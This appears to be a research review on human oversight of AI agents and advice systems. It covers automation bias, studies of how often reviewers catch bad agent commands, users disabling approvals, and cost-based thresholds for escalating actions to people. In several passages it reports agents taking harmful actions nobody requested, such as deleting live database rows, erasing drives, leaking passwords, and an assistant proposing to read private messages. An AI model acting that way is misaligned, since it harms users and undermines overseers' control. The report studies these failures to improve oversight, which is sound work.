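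Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages nor adding a second person made a difference. This casts some doubt on rules that require two people to approve an action. However, each pair shared one screen, and only one person pressed the buttons. The EU AI Act's rule for biometric identification is stricter because each person must confirm the match separately. A company that wants two approvals should probably hide each reviewer's answer from the other.

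The physicians in the 2025 trial had much more training than the students and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But a company should not assume that an hour of training, or a reminder to be careful, will make its reviewers reliable.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject advice they should follow. In a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, a language model read some clinicians' notes and alerted them to possible problems (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the model's most serious alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

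The model did not significantly reduce treatment failures, which affected about 2% of patients with or without it. Agweyu and colleagues say that uneven use of the advice may have weakened any benefit. The low failure rate also made a small improvement hard to detect.

Another evaluation in Kenya, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, suggests one reason why clinicians ignored good advice. Clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool after it gave responses that did not fit, and they then ignored many beneficial recommendations. Similarly, if most of the refunds that a refund agent escalates have nothing wrong with them, the supervisor could learn to disregard its warnings, including the few that matter.

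A supervisor who trusts the agent less stops more bad refunds but also refuses more good ones, so raising or lowering trust cannot reduce both errors. To review better, the supervisor needs evidence about the particular refund that helps show whether it is good or bad.

### When people and AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did separately and together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

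People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Experiments | People and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
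| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19, which could be chance |

In over 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They compare two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

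For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 100 birds, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. An October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *AutoAnalysis* covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers call that finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents did almost all the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers made only small checks.

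Human review may lower average performance as models improve. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment. Where models do perform better, a doctor who overrules the model whenever the two disagree could make care worse.

But average performance is an incomplete measure of review because it usually counts every mistake equally. A supervisor who wrongly delays ten $60 refunds and stops one $900 fraud has made more wrong decisions than right ones, but has probably saved the company money. Reviewers may also know things the model does not, such as a new fraud warning. Vaccaro's results are a good reason to give the supervisor the part of the decision that depends on such knowledge and let software do the rest, such as comparing the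 amount with the order.

### Human oversight of government algorithms

Governments use algorithms to help decide who receives benefits, whom to investigate and whom to release from jail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of these algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials can overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement is meaningful.

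Green argues that the experiments give little reason to expect officials to do this well, since people follow bad advice and override good advice. If so, the policies create a false sense of security. They can also make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because an agency that could not defend letting the algorithm decide can point to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that official.

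In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. This safeguard therefore depended on judges giving the score the right weight without knowing how the company had calculated it.

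Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it before the agency proceeds.

Some experiments in public administration are less discouraging than those with pilots and radiologists. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. This weakens the idea that officials defer especially to computers. But officials may follow wrong advice from either source, so the finding does not rebut Green's claim that they are poor at catching mistakes.

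Others reply that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person may also be there to treat those affected with dignity, to take responsibility or to slow a process down. A benefits officer who listens to an appeal is useful even if they rarely detect a faulty score. This is a reason to give the officer time and authority, but it does not make the score more reliable. Crootof and colleagues also criticise laws that add a person without working out what that person is supposed to do.

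Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long each one serves. This is compatible with much of what Green wants. Green's proposal has a weakness similar to the one it is meant to fix, because a public body can approve an agency's evidence as carelessly as an official approves a score.

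Green seems right to demand evidence, and a company can provide it more easily than a government can, by planting errors to see whether the refunds supervisor catches them.

### From advice to actions

The radiologists who received a wrong suggestion could still check it against the mammogram. A supervisor who sees only an agent's summary may have nothing to check it against, because the agent usually selects the information that accompanies its request. Even a reviewer who never deferred to the agent would then approve bad refunds. Before blaming automation bias for a low detection rate, a company should check whether reviewers had enough information to find the mistakes.

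Errors of omission may matter more with agents than with advice systems, because a good boundary lets most actions run without flagging them. The students in the simulator missed events they would almost certainly have noticed without an aid. A supervisor who receives the doubtful refunds has a similar reason to assume the rest are fine, and may stop looking at the log. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of the refunds that ran automatically.

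The error rates in these experiments do not transfer directly to AI agents. Advice was wrong for 12 of 100 events in the simulator, 12 of 40 mammograms and half the cases in the clinical trials that used altered recommendations. If a refund agent is wrong once in a hundred times, its supervisor may well miss a larger share of the mistakes because they are rare. But a refund is often easier to check than a diagnosis, because the order record shows what the customer paid, while a physician working on a written case has no record of the right answer.

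A physician who ignores a recommendation still has to choose a treatment, but if a supervisor ignores a request, the refund waits or the harness applies the designer's rule for expired requests. Approving the request takes one click, while refusing it often means writing a reason or handling the customer personally, so agreeing with the machine is again the easiest response.

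## How well people catch bad agent actions

Researchers have recently begun to measure how well people review an agent's actions and finished work. Depending on the study, reviewers stopped between about one in seven and three in four of the bad actions they saw.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026, when it announced that "auto mode" would become the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's commands and blocks those it judges dangerous, so users no longer approve each command.

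A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even when approved.

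The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which, according to Anthropic, people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

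Adding the testers' judgement to the automated reviewer's would have helped little. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the reviewer let through, so blocking every command that either refused would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than testers who had to answer every request.

The study's design is a larger source of uncertainty than chance, which could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way with this many testers. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have guessed that no command could do harm in an environment built for a study. Developers guarding their own work would probably stop more. But the testers may also have stopped more than developers would in practice, because they knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a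 real one may look routine. Their expertise is also uncertain, since they are described as "professional testers" in Anthropic's article but as "developers" in its chart, according to Willison's description.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the average. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test could not compare how the same person did early and late. People who click quickly also get through more requests, so those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers the 5% is based on.

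Anthropic was also testing its own product. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many safe ones the automated reviewer blocked in the test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Willison finds it entirely believable that auto mode beats constant approval requests, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. The test is good evidence that people review long runs of routine commands badly, but poor evidence for any particular detection rate elsewhere.

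### Why an approval rate does not measure review

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Anthropic infers that many users approve commands by reflex. That is probably true, but the 97% alone can't establish it. An approval rate depends on the share of requests that are bad (*b*), the detection rate (*d*) and the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses (*f*):

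approval rate = 1 − (*b* × *d*) − ((1 − *b*) × *f*).

Two reviewers can both approve 97% of requests but catch very different numbers of bad ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, a careful reviewer might stop nine of them and refuse 21 good requests, perhaps because they were badly timed. A careless reviewer might stop one bad request and refuse 29 good ones.

Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

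The figure for plans has a similar weakness, since a rejection is not necessarily a caught mistake. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. The contrast does show that Claude Code's users don't approve everything it proposes. They seem to engage more with plans, which come up less often than shell commands and are easier to have an opinion about.

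Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the paid testers, these users had real work at stake. But they also chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

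### Everyday users and an agent that does too much

Yan, who built the tool classifier described earlier, also tested people without software backgrounds, and preregistered the hypotheses and main analyses. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages.

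Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 participants approved or refused every action;
- 44 had automated screening, in which a model let eight necessary actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant;
- 35 wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

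Participants who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% for those with automated screening and 40% for those who set their own rules. After statistical adjustment, the rules group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed everything (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

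The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 (81%) to "ask", which only postponed the decision. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Nobody needed the assistant to read private information that day, so choosing "never" for that would have stopped both attempts without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

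The table shows the share of requests that participants approved. The last column includes only participants whose rules sent the action back to them.

| Excessive action | Approving every action | Automated screening | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
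| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The screening model escalated every excessive action, but 46% of them still ran because people approved them. Only better review could have stopped these actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a similar result from a comparison of oversight strategies, in which the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

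It is unclear why the rules group approved so many actions. Its approval rate is higher partly because it leaves out the actions that the group's more cautious members had banned. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the group's 40% blocking rate counts the banned actions and is still the lowest. People who have just written rules may assume that any action that reaches them has already passed a check.

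The recruitment also raises doubts. Yan's software initially assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan then recruited extra participants for the rules group alone because it was small. The extra participants did not create the result, since among the 94 usable participants recruited before then, the rules group blocked 25 points less than the group that approved everything. But only 16 of those 94 were in the rules group, which would rarely happen by chance if each group was equally likely. More people may have quit the version that began with writing rules, so those who stayed could differ from the people in the other groups.

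People also sometimes want an excessive action. Most participants seemed happy for the assistant to call the airport, but Yan counts each of those approvals as a failure. Excluding that action, people asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the excessive ones, and those with screening blocked 60%. Still, some approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In the rules group, people later received 56 requests for actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

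### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills reviewed finished code. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect in two, and had a silent defect in two. The obvious defects failed an automatic check and came with a comment explaining the problem, while the silent defects passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

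The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants readily identified the obvious defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones, or 39%. Of the 43 failures, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Nor was the problem a lack of activity, since participants went beyond the required check in all but six tasks. They lost most of the defects at a later stage:

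| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

One task shows why general checks fail. The code had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer has to recognize that refunds could go wrong before testing them, and asking the agent to "check the code" leaves that step to the agent.

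Confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people also missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps. A new display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves about one point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they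 were reading and thinking. Software that judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes would therefore miss some of the most useful work.

The fix rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen which of their earlier solutions had failed. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice and feedback may each explain some of this improvement. The reminder from a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

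The overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time, so a different set of six tasks could easily have produced an overall figure of 20% or 60%.

### When people stop reviewing

All of these experiments require people to answer each request, but at work people can turn the requests off, and many do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of these, someone had suffered harm, such as an erased drive or a leaked password. The rest described an attack that worked or a weakness that nobody had exploited. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent.

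Zhong and colleagues classed user review as one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of those, or about three-quarters, the user had let actions run without approval, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode", so nobody reviewed them. In 31, the user saw a request that did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains. Six reports involved both problems.

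No one can calculate a detection rate from these reports, because developers who refuse a bad command have little reason to post about it, and the number of commands that ran safely over the same period is unknown. The reports do show that an approval system can fail even when reviewers make no bad decisions. According to Zhong and colleagues, users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

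Anthropic's settings data suggest that this behaviour is common. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python command also allows a Python script that deletes files. At some point, 62% of users had turned off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

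People who leave approval requests on often admit they don't read them carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who does read them called it "really exhausting". The 48% may be an overestimate, since people who skim can believe they read carefully.

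Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not reliably more careful when approving its actions. Among 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, a difference too small to be reliable. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

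Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who looked at the exact changes an agent had made to the code tended to review risky actions more closely.

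### Why the detection rates differ

The figures in this table come from very different situations.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad items | How common they were | Share stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | A dangerous command | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more other requests | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | People who know Python | Silent defects in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
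| Yan, automated screening | People without software backgrounds | Actions beyond the task | 7 of 10 requests | 54% |
| Yan, approving every action | People without software backgrounds | Actions beyond the task | 7 of 18 requests | 60% |

The studies differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference affected the results, but there is some separate evidence on each one.

Yan's participants read plain sentences that included the amount or recipient, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". Coding agents usually show a raw command on a single line, which Wang and colleagues identify as the least informative kind of request in their survey of products. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 volunteers in which approvals of unsafe requests ranged from 24% to 55%, depending on what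 the screen showed.

Expertise helps when it concerns the thing under review. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Yan's participants needed no technical knowledge to judge whether they wanted a stranger's software reading their messages, which may be partly why they outperformed the paid testers. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that an attacker had compromised the agents they were working with. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive because they trusted the agent's process and did not question its content.

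The effects of having many requests and of bad ones being rare are hard to separate. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands is more tired than at the start, but also has more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Yan's screening cut the requests from 18 to 10 without improving detection, but this doesn't tell us much about fatigue, because 18 requests took participants less than two and a half minutes of decision time on average, which is probably too short for fatigue to set in.

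Rarity alone could explain much of the gap between Anthropic's result and the others. Bad items made up between a third and 70% of what participants saw in the other studies in the table, and half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The image-search experiment showed that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Bad actions should be much rarer in real use, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight matters most for rare events, which are also the events automation leaves people least prepared for. An experiment could measure the effect of rarity on agent review by giving similar groups the same kinds of requests and changing only the share of bad ones.

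Stakes are the least studied of these differences, since no participant in the experiments stood to lose money, data or a job. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve as much effort. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

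## Setting the threshold from costs, reviewer accuracy and workload

A reviewer who stops three bad actions in four is worth using on many more actions than one who stops one in seven. The threshold, the estimated chance of error above which the harness escalates an action, should therefore depend on the reviewer as well as the agent. It should also depend on how much harm mistakes do, how much effort reviews take, and how many requests the reviewer already has. It applies only to actions that would otherwise run automatically, since actions in the "ask" group always go to a person.

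### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs six quantities. The values in the table are invented, as are all the refund figures in the examples that follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the action is bad | Differs for each refund |
| *L* | Loss if a bad action runs | $400, including staff time and the further fraud it encourages |
| *c* | Cost of one review | $2 |
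| *d* | Detection rate | 60% |
| *f* | Share of good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses | 0 at first, then 5% |
| *B* | Cost of each wrongful refusal | $60 |

If an action runs without review, its expected cost is *qL*. If a person reviews it, the company pays for the review, still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses a bad action, and sometimes pays for a wrongful refusal:

cost with review = *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fB*.

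Review pays when this is less than *qL*. Moving the terms that contain *q* to one side gives the threshold:

review if *q* > (*c* + *fB*) / (*dL* + *fB*).

If the supervisor never refuses a good refund, *f* is zero and the threshold is *c*/(*dL*). The threshold is 0.5%, or one refund in 200, for a supervisor who catches every bad refund. It rises to 0.83% for one who catches 60% of them, and to 3.7% for one who catches 13.6%, the detection rate among the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment.

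On these figures, a company that finds its reviewers missing errors should send them fewer actions until it has improved the review, because each review still costs $2 but prevents less damage. With a detection rate of 13.6%, review never saves more than it costs if a mistake costs less than about $15.

Wrongful refusals also raise the threshold. If the supervisor refuses one in 20 good refunds and each wrongful refusal costs $60 in complaints and lost business, the threshold at a detection rate of 60% rises from 0.83% to 2.1%. The company can include the cost of keeping customers waiting in *c*.

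### Chow's rule and Horvitz's two thresholds

With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is *c*/*L*, a form of a rule that C. K. Chow developed for pattern recognition. Chow's early work was on character-reading machines that could reject a character instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate changes with the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model, in which a system should reject a case when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. That cost is fixed, so the rule does not account for how well a person handles the rejected cases.

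Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. The refund company can similarly predict its number of errors by adding up the estimated chances of error for the refunds that run automatically. If 900 run with a 0.2% chance of error each, it should expect 1.8 errors, as long as the estimates are calibrated.

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same kind of reasoning to software that acts for a user. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Each choice has one value if the user wants the meeting and another if not, as in this invented example:

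| | User wants a meeting | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The expected value of each choice is the average of its two values, weighted by the chance that the user wants a meeting. Doing nothing is best when that chance is below 33%, asking from 33% to 75%, and acting above 75%. These thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before opening one. LookOut let users enter their own values or set the thresholds directly.

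As a third option, the refund agent can refuse a refund without asking anyone. With a detection rate of 60%, a 5% wrongful refusal rate and a $60 cost for each wrongful refusal, automatic refusal becomes cheaper than review when the chance of error exceeds about 25%, because the supervisor would let too many bad refunds through. But no one would then correct the software's mistake when it refuses an honest customer, so the company would need to offer an appeal and include its cost in the comparison.

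### A day of refunds

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, in three groups:

| Chance of error | Refunds | Bad refunds expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 900 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 80 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 20 | 4.0 |

With no wrongful refusals and a 60% detection rate, the threshold is 0.83%, so the supervisor should review the riskiest 100. The next table compares this policy with alternatives.

| What the supervisor reviews | Detection rate | Bad refunds that run | Losses | Review cost | Total |
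|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7.4 | $2,960 | $0 | $2,960 |
| The riskiest 20 | 60% | 5.0 | $2,000 | $40 | $2,040 |
| The riskiest 100 | 60% | 4.0 | $1,616 | $200 | $1,816 |
| All 1,000, just as carefully | 60% | 3.0 | $1,184 | $2,000 | $3,184 |
| All 1,000, less carefully | 20% | 5.9 | $2,368 | $2,000 | $4,368 |

Reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, even if the heavier workload doesn't make the supervisor less careful. Checking the 900 safest refunds costs $1,800 and prevents only $432 of losses. A company that cared only about the number of bad refunds might still check them, since that would stop one more bad refund each day.

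If the longer queue lowers the detection rate to 20%, more bad refunds go out than when the supervisor reviews only 100 requests. Reviewing every request lets fewer through only if the detection rate stays above about 45%. The rate will probably fall somewhat, because the supervisor has ten times as many requests to check and less than 1% of them are bad, compared with 5.6% in the shorter queue.

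The threshold formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but changing the threshold changes the length and content of the queue, which can affect how many bad refunds the supervisor catches. A shorter queue could therefore be better than the one the formula gives. For example, if the supervisor caught more than 74% of bad refunds when reviewing only the riskiest 20, that policy would cost less than reviewing 100 and catching 60%. A company should use the formula to find a starting point, then measure the detection rate at a few queue lengths and compare the total costs.

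When the supervisor has time for only some of the refunds above the threshold, the harness should rank them by the expected savings from review. If the loss from an error is the amount of the refund, a $190 refund with a 2% chance of error has an expected loss of $3.80, while a $20 refund with a 10% chance has an expected loss of $2. The supervisor should see the $190 refund first, even though it is more likely to be right. If some reviews take much longer than others, the harness can rank refunds by expected savings per minute of review.

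### Learning to defer

A supervisor may be good at judging photographs of damaged goods and poor at recognising stolen accounts. If the detection rate is 90% for damaged-goods refunds and 10% for stolen-account refunds, the thresholds are 0.56% and 5% respectively. With a single threshold, the supervisor would spend too much time on cases where review adds little.

Learning to defer is a way to train software to find such differences in past decisions. Madras and colleagues developed the original version in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag derived a more rigorous training method in 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard system as having two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that prediction or leave the case to a person. To make the fewest mistakes, the rejector should defer whenever

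chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the classifier is right.

The software's chance of being right and the person's chance both depend on the case. The software may keep a case it is 70% likely to get right if the person would be right 60% of the time. It may pass a case it is 95% likely to get right to the person if the person would be right 99% of the time.

Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the answers the model can give. For each past case, training raises the model's score for the correct answer. If the person got that case right, training also raises the score for "defer". In use, the system chooses the highest-scoring option and sends the case to the person if that option is "defer".

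The training data must include the person's decision and the correct answer for each case. A company that has only escalated doubtful refunds will not know how well its supervisor judges other refunds. It should also collect decisions under normal working conditions, because the standard method assumes the person answers independently of the software, but a supervisor who sees the agent's proposal may follow it.

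The basic rule also treats all mistakes as equally serious. It ignores the time that review takes, so it would send every case to a supervisor even if they were only slightly more accurate than the agent.

### Limited time and tiring reviewers

Some extensions of learning to defer include limits on the person's time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes one, DeCCaF, which accounts for the cost of different errors and how many cases each person can handle. It assumes that each person's error rate stays the same.

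But a reviewer's accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly judged healthy, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A refund supervisor whose accuracy fell in a similar way would wrongly refuse more refunds, which would raise the threshold.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that counts the cases it gives to a person. Each case tires the person slightly, so FALCON learns when to save their attention for later ones. It also keeps the person's share of the work within set limits. On four image datasets, it was generally more accurate than four earlier methods at the same level of human involvement.

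The people in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues assumed that accuracy rises during a short warm-up, falls as cases accumulate, and recovers fully overnight. On one set of images, the simulated person's accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and could fall as low as 40% to 50%. This general pattern comes from psychological research, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it in people doing these tasks.

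Mou and colleagues had the system use a person's record to learn how their accuracy changes, instead of assuming a particular curve. They tested this on simulated people based on three real image labellers whose accuracy changed over a session. Adapting to those changes raised the combined accuracy of person and software by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. When they replayed the labellers' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

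Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern. Without feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. This suggests a company could get much of the benefit from a simple timetable, such as a higher threshold late in the day, if its supervisors tire in a regular pattern. Recent results matter more when someone has an unusually bad day. The system gets those results only from cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect when the person has recovered.

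Both systems let the software decide more cases as reviewers tire. This makes sense for labelling images, where either a person or the software must label each one. It is a worse idea for an agent that spends money, because the riskiest refunds would run without review at the end of a long day. A refund can usually wait until the next morning or go to another supervisor. Mou and colleagues also warn that giving more cases to the software reduces human oversight when the software is wrong, and recommend that people remain able to override it.

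A company can also save time by asking the supervisor about only part of a decision. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this by dividing reviews of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI assessed all ten, and their method chose which ones to ask a person about. It favoured aspects where the person's opinion was hard to infer from the AI's assessment and helped predict the final score.

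A large disagreement between the AI and the person is not enough reason to ask the person. If the AI always scores originality two points too high, software can subtract the two points. A person is more useful if the AI gives nearly every paper the same originality score while people's scores vary widely. In tests on up to 3,408 papers, adding human assessments of three aspects predicted the final score almost as well as adding all ten. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract these assessments from existing reviews, so the results would probably be somewhat worse if people answered separate questions. Similarly, the refund supervisor might only need to judge whether a photograph shows damage, while software checks the date and amount.

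### A simulation in which more review is less safe

Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue affects the best escalation rate for a coding agent. The simulation used 125 actions, chosen to include many difficult ones. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The system escalated actions that scored at or above a cut-off.

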